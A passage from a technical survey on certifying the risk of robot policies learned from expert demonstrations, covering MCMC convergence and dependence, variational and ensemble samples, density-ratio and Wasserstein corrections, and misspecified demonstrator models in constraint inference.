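To use the total variation inequality, the designer needs a number for the distance. Some methods estimate an upper bound on it, notably the one of Biswas, Jacob and Vanetti (2019), in *Estimating Convergence of Markov chains with L-Lag Couplings*. They run two copies of the chain, one L steps ahead of the other, and use related random numbers so that the copies tend to meet and then stay together. If τ is the step at which the leading copy meets the other, the distance after t steps satisfies

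TV ≤ E [ max { 0, ⌈(τ − L − t)/L⌉ } ]

where ⌈·⌉ means rounding up. With L = 100 and t = 500, a pair contributes nothing if it meets by step 600, and 1 if it meets between steps 601 and 700. If three of 500 pairs meet in the second interval and the rest meet earlier, the estimated bound is 0.6%. *A simple Markov chain for independent Bernoulli variables conditioned on their sum* (2020) used 500 pairs in this way to find when the bound fell below 1%. *Mixing times of data-augmentation Gibbs samplers for high-dimensional probit regression* (2025) applied the method to a regression model.

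The bound holds for the expected value, but the designer can only estimate that value by averaging over a limited number of pairs. Suppose both copies start in the first explanation, meet within 50 steps, and would each leave that explanation only once in a million steps. Then about one pair in 10,000 includes a copy that leaves before meeting the other. Such pairs may take millions of steps to meet, so they dominate the expected value, but there is a 95% chance that a sample of 500 pairs includes none. The estimate would then be close to zero even though the distance is 10%. Dispersed starting points help with this too, because copies in different explanations take a long time to meet.

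*General coupling-based f-divergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo* (Corenflos and Dau, 2025) extends coupling to a wider class of distances and also obtains importance weights for the draws. Its bounds hold asymptotically and are more conservative than the earlier coupling estimates of total variation.

*Self-Certifying Transport MCMC via Dual Spectral-Gap Certificates* (Hu, 2026) certifies a lower bound on the spectral gap of a chain whose proposals come from a neural network trained to imitate the posterior. The spectral gap determines how quickly the chain forgets its start. If the logarithm of the ratio between posterior and proposal density varies by at most C, the gap is at least 2/(1 + e^C). For C = 2, this bound is about 0.24, so the error shrinks by at least that fraction per step in a suitable measure.

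C is hard to find. One of Hu's certificates covers nearly the whole range of proposals with test points, but it weakens rapidly above about six dimensions and is useless by 20. The other removes the most extreme ratios and certifies the chain only on the remaining core. This works in 20 dimensions, but the core is guaranteed to be large only under the proposal distribution, not under the posterior. If the network never learned to propose the second explanation, the test points would probably not include it, and the certificate could still look excellent. Hu's method also assumes continuous parameters, so it doesn't directly apply to maps of forbidden cells.

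Matsui Smola's paper gives an error bound that remains valid however often the designer checks it. The bound requires reference values of known accuracy for the posterior. Independent posterior draws could provide them, but a designer who had such draws wouldn't need the chain. The main version also requires a limit on the part of the error that the diagnostics don't measure, which can come from a limit on the chain's initial error. A simpler version doesn't have this second requirement. Both versions bound a distance based on averages of certain functions, and this distance can be small even when the total variation distance is large.

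### Dependent draws

Suppose the chain has converged, so every draw comes from the posterior, but the draws are dependent. The simplest case is a sampler that draws independently but repeats each draw m times. If m = 10, then 140 draws contain only 14 different scenarios. In the clearance example, these 14 scenarios miss the 5% level with probability 0.95¹⁴, or 49%, whereas the formula with N = 140 gives 0.08%. The designer needs 1,350 draws to get the 135 different scenarios that the theorem requires.

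Replacing N with the effective sample size would give the right answer for this sampler, where it is N/10, but not in general, because the effective sample size is defined for the average of one particular quantity. Suppose each hypothesis consists of a clearance and a rule, either on or off, that forbids the left side. The rule is on with posterior probability 8%. The sampler draws a new clearance independently at every step, but once the rule is on, it turns off with probability 1% per step.

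The effective sample size for the clearance is N, yet the probability that 135 consecutive draws all lack the rule is 82%, compared with 0.001% for independent draws. If the robot then passes on the left, its risk is above 8%. The effective sample size for the rule itself would be much smaller, but the designer can't estimate it from draws in which the rule never appears. Also, no general theorem lets an effective sample size replace N in the scenario bound. An effective sample size matches the variance of an average, whereas the bound depends on the probability that an event never appears in the draws.

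### Thinning

Thinning means keeping only every r-th draw. How far apart the draws must be depends on the mixing coefficient κ(r), which *Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method with Dependent Data* (2024) defines for general sequences. It measures how much knowing the past changes the probabilities of events at least r steps later. For a converged Markov chain, κ(r) is the average total variation distance from the posterior r steps after a known hypothesis. It often falls geometrically, and *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a bound of the form

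κ(r) ≤ C |λ|^r

where C is a constant and λ is an eigenvalue of the chain's transition matrix with absolute value below 1.

A guarantee for one thinned chain takes three steps. It isn't a published scenario theorem either, but it combines known results.

1. After burn-in, the first kept draw comes from a distribution within distance δ of the posterior. The whole chain then matches one that started in the posterior, except with probability at most δ.
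2. In that chain, independent posterior draws can replace the N kept draws, and all of them match except with probability at most (N − 1)κ(r).
3. Independent draws lead to a policy with V above ε with probability at most β.

Adding these probabilities gives

P { V(x_N) > ε } ≤ β + δ + (N − 1) κ(r)

The burn-in error δ counts only once, because every later draw follows from the first. The second step uses a coupling lemma by Henry Berbee. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) outlines how to apply it to blocks of dependent data, and *Sequential Knockoffs for Variable Selection in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses it to extend results for independent data to dependent data.

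In the clearance example with κ(r) = 0.99^r and a total failure probability of 0.001, the designer might allow 0.0005 for β, which requires 149 draws, and 0.00025 each for burn-in and dependence. The draws must then be 1,323 steps apart, for a total of about 197,000 steps. Designers usually choose r from the autocorrelation. If they accepted an autocorrelation of 5%, they would keep a draw every 300 steps, but then (N − 1)κ(r) would be about 7 and the bound would be useless. The sample might still be good, because the bound allows for the worst kind of dependence.

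Other published results for dependent data come from learning theory. Truong's *Generalization Error Bounds on Deep Learning with Markov Datasets* gives bounds with added terms that depend on the spectral gap 1 − λ. For functions with values between 0 and 1, one of these terms contributes at least √(2/(N(1 − λ))). With the 7,750 scenarios from the earlier grid example and λ = 0.95, this is 7%, so that term alone exceeds the 5% risk level.

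Some such term is necessary because no bound that depends only on N can hold for every stationary sequence. For example, a chain that draws its first sample from the posterior and then copies it forever is stationary, but it provides only one distinct scenario, however large N is. In the clearance example, this scenario misses the 5% level with probability 95%.

### One chain per scenario

Running a separate chain for each scenario removes the dependence completely, as long as the chains use independent starts and random numbers. Lefringhausen and colleagues mention the drawback that every chain needs its own burn-in. For a rigorous guarantee, separate chains can still take less computation than thinning, because the remaining error enters ε only once instead of entering β up to N times.

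In the clearance example, suppose the distance from the posterior after t steps is C · 0.99^t. To guarantee a risk level of 5% under the posterior with a burn-in error of 0.1%, the designer needs a risk level of 4.9% under q, which requires 138 scenarios. The table compares the total number of steps for β = 0.001, with κ(r) = 0.99^r in both rows.

| Procedure | Good starts (C = 1) | Poor starts (C = 1,000) |
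|---|---|---|
| One chain per scenario | 95,000 | 190,000 |
| One thinned chain | 197,000 | 197,000 |

The separate chains can also run in parallel. The earlier estimate of nine days for the 7,750 scenarios on the grid assumed that draws 100 steps apart were independent. If κ(r) is 0.95^r and the designer allows 10⁻⁶ for dependence, the draws must be 444 steps apart, which would take 40 days. Separate chains with good starts would take about 12 days, with a burn-in error of 0.1%.

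All these figures assume that the designer knows how quickly the chain converges, which is rarely the case. Otherwise, separate chains with dispersed starts have the further advantage of being less likely to miss an explanation. With 135 chains that each find the second explanation with probability 10%, the probability that all of them miss it is less than one in a million. A single thinned chain will miss it if the chain never leaves the first explanation it finds.

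### Avoiding the chain

When the set of hypotheses is small enough, the designer can compute the unnormalized posterior probability of every hypothesis and divide each by the total. The designer can then draw independent samples from the exact posterior. With a set as small as the 25 temporal formulas of Shah and colleagues, the designer can also compute V directly by summation and doesn't need a scenario bound.

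Checking every hypothesis is possible more often than the use of MCMC suggests. Papadimitriou and Brown ran a random walk for a problem with four features, which has only 16 combinations of constraint indicators. The penalty weights are continuous, but if each had 50 possible values, each feature would have 51 options, including no constraint, and there would be 51⁴, or 6.8 million, hypotheses. At 10,000 likelihoods per second, checking them all would take 11 minutes.

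Maps are harder to enumerate because each one requires solving a planning problem. With 20 doubtful cells there are about a million maps, which take 12 days at one second each. A prior that allows at most three forbidden cells leaves 166,751 maps on a grid of 100 cells, which take about 46 hours. Without that limit, a grid of this size has far too many maps to enumerate.

Rejection sampling also gives exact, independent draws. The designer draws a hypothesis from the prior and accepts it with probability equal to its likelihood divided by the largest possible likelihood. In the corridor after three detours, the designer accepts two thirds of the draws. The acceptance rate falls as the demonstrations become more informative.

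Some continuous posteriors also allow direct sampling, such as Chou and colleagues' union of boxes. *Local Violation Certification for Linear Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) gives a direct sampler for a linear problem with Gaussian uncertainty, along with the sampler's accuracy in total variation. A designer could therefore insert that number into the inequality for V without estimating how far a chain has converged.

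## Samples from variational approximations and ensembles

Variational inference and ensembles produce constraint hypotheses faster than a Markov chain does. Variational inference replaces the posterior p(θ | D) with a simpler distribution, and an ensemble is a set of constraint models that the designer trains separately on the same demonstrations. A Markov chain that works properly gets closer to the posterior the longer it runs, but with these two methods the sampling distribution q usually remains different from the posterior however long the computer runs.

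### Fitting a simpler distribution

Variational inference starts with a family of distributions that are easy to sample, such as all normal distributions with independent parameters. It then looks for the member q that is closest to the posterior, usually by minimizing the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence

KL(q ‖ p) = E_q [ ln q(θ) − ln p(θ | D) ]

The posterior density contains the unknown total p(D), but this only adds a constant. The same q therefore maximizes the evidence lower bound, which a computer can evaluate:

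E_q [ ln p(D | θ) ] − KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term favours hypotheses that explain the demonstrations, and the second penalizes departures from the prior. Once the designer has fitted q, drawing independent samples from it takes almost no time. The scenario theorems and the validation test then hold exactly for q rather than for the posterior.

*Bayesian Chance Constrained Optimization* (Jaiswal, Honnappa and Rao, 2021) describes choosing variational methods over Markov chains as trading variance for bias. If the variational family doesn't contain the posterior, some bias always remains. The designer can't determine its size from the evidence lower bound, because the bound equals ln p(D) − KL(q ‖ p) and p(D) is unknown.

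### Why the approximation is often too narrow

The KL divergence averages over q, so it becomes large when q gives probability to hypotheses that the posterior almost rules out, but increases little when q leaves out hypotheses that the posterior supports. In the earlier obstacle example, one of the two explanations has posterior probability 10%. If q ignores that explanation and matches the other exactly, the divergence is only −ln 0.9, or about 0.105.

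Assuming independent parameters also narrows q. Suppose the expert passes the obstacle at the required clearance θ plus a personal margin m, and the robot knows neither. The demonstrations determine the sum fairly well, so a larger θ implies a smaller m. If the posterior is normal with a correlation of −0.745, its probability lies along a diagonal ridge. A distribution with independent θ and m can't follow the ridge, so the best fit shrinks until most of it lies on top. The posterior standard deviation of θ is 0.3, but the fitted one is

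0.3 × √(1 − 0.745²) = 0.2

This is the standard deviation that θ would have if the designer already knew m.

| Risk under q | Clearance | Risk under the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.33 m | 13.6% |
| 1% | 2.47 m | 6.0% |
| 0.1% | 2.62 m | 2.0% |
| 0.0001% | 2.95 m | 0.077% |

The posterior risk is 2.7 times the stated risk when the stated risk is 5%, but over 700 times when it is one in a million. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 19.4%, so the total variation inequality guarantees only that the decision with a stated risk of 5% has a posterior risk of at most about 24%.

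A scenario program can mask this error. With 135 draws from q, the median clearance is 2.51 m, which has a posterior risk of 4.3%. This meets the 5% limit only because scenario solutions are conservative. The probability of exceeding the limit is 40%, although the theorem would give 0.1% for exact draws. More draws do help here, since they reach further into the tail of q, and 1,012 would bring the probability back to 0.1%. But a designer who doesn't know the posterior can't calculate that number. Discarding scenarios increases the risk by removing the excess conservatism. After 29 discards from 1,000 draws, the median posterior risk is 10.4%.

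The approximation can also be too wide in some directions. In the example with the expert's margin, q overstates the spread of θ + m if θ and m have equal standard deviations. Jaiswal and colleagues plot the acceptable decisions for a constraint with two correlated parameters. When the correlation is positive, some decisions are acceptable under the approximation but not under the posterior. The error is small at a correlation of 0.1. A decision that weights both parameters equally and has a 10% risk under q has an 11.2% risk under the posterior.

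### Limiting the density ratio

The bound V(π) ≤ M · V_q(π) requires that no hypothesis be more than M times as probable under the posterior as under q. If q is too narrow, there may be no such M. In the clearance example, the ratio of the posterior to q is about 14,700 at 1.2 m above the mean and grows without limit farther out.

A weaker version allows exceptions. If the ratio is at most M except on a set of hypotheses with posterior probability δ, then

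V(π) ≤ M · V_q(π) + δ

because the exceptional hypotheses can add at most δ. Within 0.7 m of the mean, the ratio is at most about 20, and this range contains 98% of the posterior. A clearance with a 0.1% risk under q therefore has a posterior risk of at most about 4%, compared with 19.5% from the total variation inequality. Reaching 0.1% takes 6,905 draws at β = 0.001, and the designer still has to justify the values of M and δ.

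Widening q before sampling is often easier. With a standard deviation of 0.4 m, the ratio of the posterior density to q's density is highest at the mean, where it is 4/3. A risk of 3.75% under the widened q then guarantees 5% under the posterior, and 181 draws are enough. This works only if the posterior's tail is no heavier than the widened q's.

### Weighting the draws

Importance weighting corrects the draws by giving each one the weight w(θ) = p(θ | D)/q(θ). The designer then estimates V for a finished policy as the total weight of the hypotheses the policy violates, divided by the total weight of all draws. The unknown p(D) cancels in the division, but each weight still requires the likelihood of the demonstrations. For a map of forbidden states, the designer therefore has to solve one planning problem per draw, as in each step of the random walk.

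The weights must not vary too much. If q and the posterior are normal distributions with the same mean, the variance of the weights is finite only if the standard deviation of q is more than 71% of the posterior's, or 0.212 m here. At 0.2 m the variance is infinite, so most samples underestimate V, until a rare draw with a very large weight makes the estimate jump. If the standard deviation of q is increased to 0.4 m, 1,000 weighted draws are equivalent to about 900 exact draws from the posterior, as measured by effective sample size.

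If the designer knows an upper limit on the weights, rejection sampling with q in place of the prior is better still, because it gives exact posterior draws. With a limit of 4/3, the designer keeps three quarters of the draws from q, so 135 scenarios take about 180 draws. The method becomes much less efficient with more parameters. With 20 independent parameters and a ratio of up to 4/3 for each, the overall limit is about 315, so the designer keeps about one draw in 315.

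*Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization* (2024) compares density-ratio corrections with planning for the worst distribution inside a ball around the original one. In its Gaussian example, one variable's mean shifts by s and a second variable's mean shifts by the same amount, so the ball needs a radius of √2 · s to include the new distribution. The decision must then also withstand equally large shifts in other directions. A density-ratio correction avoids this extra caution, but the designer has to know or estimate the ratio.

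### Enlarging each constraint

A Wasserstein distance bounds the error without a density ratio. It is the smallest average distance over which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025) use it in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*. In the terms used here, if the Wasserstein distance between q and the posterior is at most μ, then for any radius R > 0

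V(π) ≤ V_q^R(π) + μ/R

Here V_q^R(π) is the probability that a hypothesis drawn from q lies within distance R of one that π violates. The designer therefore requires π to satisfy every hypothesis within distance R of each sample.

The proof pairs each posterior hypothesis with a draw from q so that the average distance within pairs is μ. If π violates a posterior hypothesis whose paired draw is within distance R, it also violates the enlarged constraint for that draw. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the paired draw is further away than R is at most μ/R.

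The correction can be very cautious. In the clearance example μ is 0.08 m, so μ/R alone exceeds 5% unless R is at least 1.6 m. The smallest clearance that the bound certifies at 5% is 4.24 m, although 2.49 m would be enough. Markov's inequality allows for a few pairs that are very far apart, which doesn't happen with these two distributions. If the designer can instead limit the root-mean-square distance, which is 0.1 m here, the same proof replaces μ/R with (0.1/R)² and certifies 2.96 m. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes a similar point about robust conformal methods, which avoid excessive caution when the shift is small.

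The bound also needs a sensible distance between hypotheses. For maps, a distance that measures how far an obstacle's edge has moved would be more useful than the number of cells with different labels. If the distance is the number of differing cells, a radius of 1 allows any one cell to become forbidden, so every route fails. With a smaller radius, the enlarged constraint is just the original map, and the bound is no better than total variation.

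For convex programs that penalize violations instead of forbidding them, Campi and colleagues also bound V_q^R from the training scenarios. They count every scenario that has a hypothesis within distance R that the decision violates, plus any other scenario whose constraint holds with equality. The decision doesn't have to be robust, and the designer can try several radii if they divide β among the radii.

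One example encloses 500 random points from a disk in the smallest convex shape that contains them. For μ = 0.001, with 30 radii and a total β of 0.001, the certified probability that a new point from a shifted distribution falls outside the shape was 20.9%. Under two unfavourable shifts constructed to be of the permitted size, the probabilities were 7.2% and 11.8%.

They also tested enlarged constraints on flight data from a NASA scale-model aircraft, using 12 flights to predict a band for the wing's lift and four others to test it. Enlarging each data point to cover the usual variation between flights made the band 18% wider. Its errors on the new flights fell from 1.9% to 0.3%, and the certified risk, which allows for any deviation of that size, fell from 12.0% to 2.9%.

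In *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach*, Pantazis, Mignoni and colleagues (2025) applied the Wasserstein bound to scheduling energy storage in the batteries of parked electric cars. They tested the plans on 40 shifted distributions. The robust plan's average violation rate stayed below its certified level. With 2,000 scenarios, the ordinary plan's violation rate exceeded the robust plan's certified level. However, averaging over the 40 distributions could hide a high violation rate on one of them.

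All these results require the user to supply μ. For a variational posterior, estimating μ requires accurate posterior samples, which the designer was trying to avoid generating. One option is to measure μ on a smaller version of the problem where exact sampling is possible, and hope that the error is similar on the full problem.

### What more data can and cannot correct

Jaiswal and colleagues study chance constraints in which a variational approximation replaces the posterior. For a single constraint, they prove that as the number of observations n grows, the optimal value converges in probability to the optimal value for a designer who knows the true parameter. The proof assumes, among other things, that the variational family contains distributions that concentrate on the true parameter.

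They also limit how often the approximation accepts a bad decision. If a decision breaks the true constraint, the probability over the random data that its risk under q is at most ε is no more than

C (a_n + b_n) / (1 − ε)

where C is a constant and a_n describes how quickly the exact posterior converges. The term b_n is the smallest average KL divergence per observation that the variational family allows.

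Jaiswal and colleagues call this a finite-sample guarantee, but a designer can't use it as a certificate. It covers a decision fixed before the data arrive, whereas the optimizer uses the data to choose its decision. Also, b_n depends on the unknown true parameter, and Jaiswal and colleagues give no value for C. In their main example, a_n and b_n are both proportional to (ln n)/n, which is 0.4% for 2,000 observations. The bound could therefore be a few percent or above 100%, depending on the constants.

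More data don't correct the relative width of q either. If a hundred times as many demonstrations reduce the posterior standard deviation to 0.03 m and the correlation stays the same, the standard deviation of q is 0.02 m. At ε = 5%, the robot's clearance is then less than 2 cm too small, and this error goes to zero as data accumulate, but the posterior risk stays at 13.6%.

The theory also assumes that enough data can distinguish the true parameter from the alternatives. In the corridor with cells A and B, no number of detours can reveal which cell is forbidden, so the result doesn't apply.

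Jaiswal and colleagues tested the method on a service system with unknown arrival and service rates, using it to find the smallest number of servers that would keep delays rare. Over 250 simulated datasets, the variational solution and one based on 1,000 Markov chain samples approached the correct number of servers at almost the same rate. Both took about 30 seconds. With only 200 samples, the Markov chain took eight seconds but gave worse solutions. This was an easy test for an approximation that treats the parameters as independent, because the arrival and service rates were also independent in the exact posterior.

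They prefer variational methods partly because a chance constraint estimated from samples can make the set of feasible decisions non-convex. That objection doesn't apply to a scenario program that enforces every sample.

### Variational constraint learning

Variational inference can handle continuous states and neural networks, for which a random walk over maps is impractical. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduces one such method, VICRL. For each state-action pair, a network outputs the two parameters of a Beta distribution over φ(s, a), a number between 0 and 1 that measures how permissible the action is. The cost is 1 − φ(s, a). Training alternates between fitting these distributions using the evidence lower bound and training a policy that must satisfy all the sampled constraints.

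If the designer draws each pair's cost separately, the samples have the same defect as the separately drawn cells described earlier. The approximation can be right about every cell and still give far too narrow a distribution for the total cost of a route.

Liu and colleagues compared VICRL with three methods that learn a single constraint: an adversarial method, a binary classifier and a maximum-entropy method. Five tasks used simulated robots with a forbidden region, and two used simulated highway driving with a limit on speed or on distance to other cars. The table shows how often each trained policy broke the true constraint in 100 test runs.

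| Task | Adversarial | Classifier | Maximum entropy | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 0% | 47% | 40% | 0% |
| Ant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 58% | 73% | 39% |
| Walker | 0% | 0% | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer | 42% | 84% | 88% | 59% |
| Highway, speed | 14% | 33% | 31% | 24% |
| Highway, distance | 19% | 33% | 41% | 31% |

VICRL has the lowest average violation rate, 23%, and Liu and colleagues attribute its generally good results to enforcing all the sampled constraints. The adversarial method averages 25%, but its driving policies earned much less reward. Enforcing samples seems to help in practice, but VICRL gives no bound on V and can't guarantee a low violation rate on its own, since one of its violation rates was 59%.

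### Too few ensemble members

An ensemble is easier to build. The designer trains the same constraint model several times with different random seeds and treats each trained model as a scenario. Suppose for now that the members are independent draws from the posterior. The zero-violation test then gives the following upper bounds on V for a fixed policy that satisfies all of them.

| Members | Upper bound at β = 0.05 | Upper bound at β = 0.001 |
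|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 75% |
| 10 | 26% | 50% |
| 20 | 14% | 29% |
| 59 | 5% | 11% |
| 135 | 2.2% | 5% |

Vignola and colleagues' race car stayed safe with an ensemble of five models, but certifying a 5% risk at 95% confidence takes 59 models. If each model takes an hour to train, training all 59 on one machine takes about two and a half days.

These figures assume that the designer didn't use the members to train the policy. If the designer did, the scenario theorem applies, and for a convex problem with five decision variables, five members give an upper bound of 99% on the violation probability at β = 0.05.

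Some designers may want to ignore one badly trained member and require the policy to satisfy only four of the five. For a fixed policy, this raises the bound from 45% to 66%. The increase is smaller for a larger ensemble.

### Draws from a training procedure

Each ensemble member is a draw from the distribution of models that the training procedure produces with different seeds. Ordinary training searches for a model that fits the demonstrations well. No step makes the frequency of a model match its posterior probability, so training more members doesn't turn them into posterior samples.

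In the clearance example, suppose each model estimates θ by minimizing a squared error that has a single minimum at 2.0 m. Every seed gives 2.0 m, so a robot that passes at that distance satisfies the constraints from all 59 ensemble members. The test would give an upper bound of 5% on the posterior risk, which is actually 50%.

Most of the corrections above fail for such an ensemble because its total variation distance from the posterior is 1 and the density ratio has no finite bound. Only the Wasserstein correction still applies. The root-mean-square distance between the ensemble and the posterior is 0.3 m, so the version with squared distances certifies a 5% risk at a clearance of 3.34 m.

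Neural networks usually have many good solutions, so different seeds give different models. But the spread among these models depends on the starting weights and the optimizer, and can be larger or smaller than the posterior uncertainty. In the corridor, a procedure that breaks ties by choosing the first cell would mark A as forbidden in every ensemble member. A policy that crosses B would then pass the test with any number of members, although its posterior risk is 50%.

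Bootstrapping, which trains each member on a random resample of the demonstrations, adds variety that does depend on the data, but it works poorly when there are few demonstrations. For example, if θ is estimated by averaging three noisy demonstrations, with a flat prior and a known noise level, the variance between bootstrap members is on average only two thirds of the posterior variance. Bootstrapping also adds no variety in the corridor, because the three detours are identical and every resample is therefore the same.

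### Errors that the members share

Ensemble members trained on the same demonstrations can all make the same mistake. The benchmark of Liu and colleagues provides some evidence of this, although it doesn't test ensembles. Its four methods differ from each other much more than the members of a typical ensemble do, yet they tended to fail on the same tasks. The violation rate averaged over methods ranged from 0.5% for the ant to 68% for the swimmer, while the rate averaged over tasks ranged only from 23% to 42% between methods.

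A policy that satisfied all four learned constraints might have done better than any of the four policies. Some failures may also have come from errors in training the policy rather than in learning the constraint. But the pattern makes it hard to treat agreement between models as independent evidence.

Flawed demonstrations are another common cause. When Liu and colleagues added runs in which the expert broke the constraint, violation rates generally rose, and even the most robust method did much worse when 80% of the runs contained violations. Every member of an ensemble trained on such runs would learn from the same false evidence.

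### Fast samples for training, accurate ones for testing

Variational draws and ensembles are still useful as training scenarios, because the validation test doesn't depend on how the designer found the policy. Only the validation samples have to come from the posterior, or from a distribution that approximates it with a known error. In the earlier grid example, separate Markov chains could draw enough of these samples in about five hours.

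A narrow approximation is a poor choice even for training, because the policy will probably fail the test. The median clearance from 135 draws with a standard deviation of 0.2 m has a posterior risk of 4.3%, and it would pass a test with 135 exact samples about once in 400 attempts. If the designer widens q to 0.4 m and takes 181 draws, the median clearance is 3.07 m and passes about 97% of the time. The robot then keeps half a metre of extra clearance that it may not need, but the designer rarely has to retrain the policy and use another share of β.

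## What the guarantee says about the true constraint

The scenario approach certifies a probability over hypotheses, but the robot works under one true constraint, which its policy either satisfies or violates. The certificate applies to the true constraint only if the designer has the right prior and the right model of the expert.

### The true constraint as one more draw

Suppose the true constraint θ₀ is a random draw from the prior, and the expert produces the demonstrations D with the probabilities p(D | θ₀) that the designer assumes. By Bayes' rule, θ₀ given D then has the posterior distribution p(θ | D), and the designer draws the scenarios θ₁, …, θ_N from the same distribution. Given D, the true constraint and the scenarios are therefore N + 1 independent draws from the posterior. This makes them exchangeable, meaning that swapping θ₀ with any scenario does not change their joint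 distribution.

The bound d/(N + 1) on the average violation probability came from setting aside one of N + 1 scenarios at random. Here the true constraint is the scenario set aside. In a convex problem, the policy therefore breaks the true constraint with probability at most d/(N + 1), which is 0.7% for the clearance example with 135 draws. With a certificate for ε and β, this probability is at most ε + β, because V is at most ε except with probability β. If the sampler is imperfect, its total variation distance from the posterior adds to either bound.

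This is an average over problems and not a promise for any one of them. Suppose robots work in many homes, and the clearance that a home requires is normally distributed with mean 2.0 m and standard deviation 0.5 m. In each home, the demonstrations give an estimate of θ with a standard error of 0.375 m. The posterior standard deviation is then 0.3 m, as in the clearance example. Each robot uses the exact 5% clearance for its own posterior, and exactly 5% of the robots pass too close. But the risk depends heavily on the home:

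| True clearance required | Probability that the robot passes too close |
|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 0.3% |
| 2.0 m | 2.0% |
| 2.5 m | 9.6% |
| 3.0 m | 29% |

The prior pulls every estimate towards 2.0 m, so the robot is not cautious enough in homes with unusually strict requirements. Such homes are rare enough that the average risk is still 5%, but the risk is higher for a family that needs 3.0 m.

### A wrong model of the demonstrator

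The average itself is wrong if the experts don't behave as the likelihood assumes. Suppose they misjudge distances and pass too close, and the posterior mean is 2.0 m when a correct model would have given 2.3 m. The robot's clearance of 2.49 m, chosen for a 5% risk, then has a true risk of about 26%.

Testing more posterior samples does not reveal this error, because at 2.49 m about 5% of new samples count as violations whether the designer tests a hundred or a million. Using samples more efficiently also raises the true risk. With 135 draws and no discards, the median clearance of 2.77 m has a true risk of 5.8%, because the extra caution happens to offset most of the error. With 5,000 draws and 203 discards, the true risk is 23%.

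More demonstrations from the same experts don't help either. If they reduce the posterior standard deviation to 3 cm, the robot passes about 5 cm beyond the posterior mean, but the true requirement is about 30 cm beyond it, so the robot will almost certainly break the constraint.

Studies of this problem mostly concern rewards, but the inference works the same way for constraints. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the most common models of the demonstrator, including optimal and noisily rational behaviour, are too simple to describe real people. How much harm this does depends on the kind of error.

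Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a negative and a positive result. The negative result is that for any dataset with continuous actions, some demonstrator behaves almost exactly as the model assumes, yet the learner gets that demonstrator's reward badly wrong. In their example, the learner sees one action. If the reward parameter is below 0.001, the demonstrator favours a tiny interval around that action by a factor of a billion relative to the model. If the interval is narrow enough, this hardly changes the demonstrator's overall behaviour, but the interval contains the only action in the data.

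Such a demonstrator is contrived. The positive result assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, with curvature at least c. The expected squared error of the inferred parameters is then at most

(2/c) · KL(true behaviour ‖ assumed behaviour)

where the divergence is an average over the states that the demonstrator visits. Improving the model therefore lowers the limit on the error. Hong and Bhatia's team also found a simple navigation problem that violates the assumption.

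Their experiments support the optimistic result. In gridworlds, the simulated demonstrators underestimated randomness or overvalued immediate rewards. In the game Lunar Lander, ten people tried to land a spacecraft and often crashed because they misjudged gravity. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate these people, then moved the learner's assumed model step by step from near-optimal play towards that policy. The error in the inferred landing site fell as the model improved, with no sign that a small modelling error caused a large mistake. However, they assumed that the data determine a unique reward, and they studied single estimates instead of posteriors. A small average error in θ doesn't guarantee a small risk either, as the 0.3 m error shows.

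Getting the type of demonstrator wrong seems to do more harm than getting a parameter wrong. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) tested this with demonstrators who were still learning their task. In 150 gridworld runs for each kind of mistake, the model treated learning demonstrators as ones whose behaviour was fixed, or the reverse, and the true reward received barely more than 4% of the posterior probability. When the model allowed for learning but had the wrong value for one learning parameter, whose true value was 0.5, the true reward received at least 20% for any assumed value from 0 to 0.8.

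A learner that assumes the wrong value of α, the expert's reliability, can still be left with a permanent error. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) bounds the resulting loss. The bound contains a term proportional to the square of the relative error in α, which no number of demonstrations removes.

### When no hypothesis is true

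The true constraint may also be missing from the hypotheses. If people want the robot to keep further away when it carries hot drinks, no single clearance θ is right. The posterior still adds up to one, so it concentrates on whichever wrong hypotheses fit best, and its samples may agree closely.

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) describes a subtler mismatch, in which constraint learning recovers a backward reachable tube instead of the constraint that the expert had in mind. This tube is the set of states from which the agent can no longer avoid breaking the constraint. A car heading for a wall at high speed is in this set well before it touches the wall. The set depends on the brakes, so a constraint learned from a car with good brakes is too small for a car with poor ones. A designer who treats the learned set as the wall itself will transfer it to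 the second car without correction, and every posterior sample will have the same fault. Zhang and colleagues likewise find that errors in a learned dynamics model affect the recovered constraints.

### Where the prior decides

The third failure can occur even when the assumptions about the expert are correct. If the demonstrations never come near a constraint, the posterior there is the same as the prior. Suppose a new task takes the robot through five cells that had no influence on the expert's route. One designer's prior makes each cell forbidden with probability 1%, independently, and another's makes it 20%. The demonstrations don't change these probabilities, so the route's violation probability is 4.9% for the first designer, who can accept it at ε = 5%, and 67% for the second. Both calculations are correct, and the demonstrations give no reason to prefer either prior.

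Methods that look for the minimal set of constraints treat every cell as safe unless the data require otherwise, so they make this choice without stating a prior. Finding the minimal set is the usual aim, according to *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026).

Villin and colleagues show that some changes to a reward, such as changes at states the expert can't reach, don't affect the expert's behaviour in a given environment. Repeating the task in that environment therefore can't reveal these changes, however many trajectories it produces.

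### Testing the sampler

Since exchangeability requires a correct sampler, it also provides a test for one. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, propose the following procedure:

1. Draw a constraint θ₀ from the prior.
2. Simulate demonstrations from the assumed likelihood under θ₀.
3. Run the sampler on these demonstrations to get L posterior draws.
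4. Choose a number that depends on the hypothesis, such as the required clearance, and count how many of the draws have a smaller value than θ₀.

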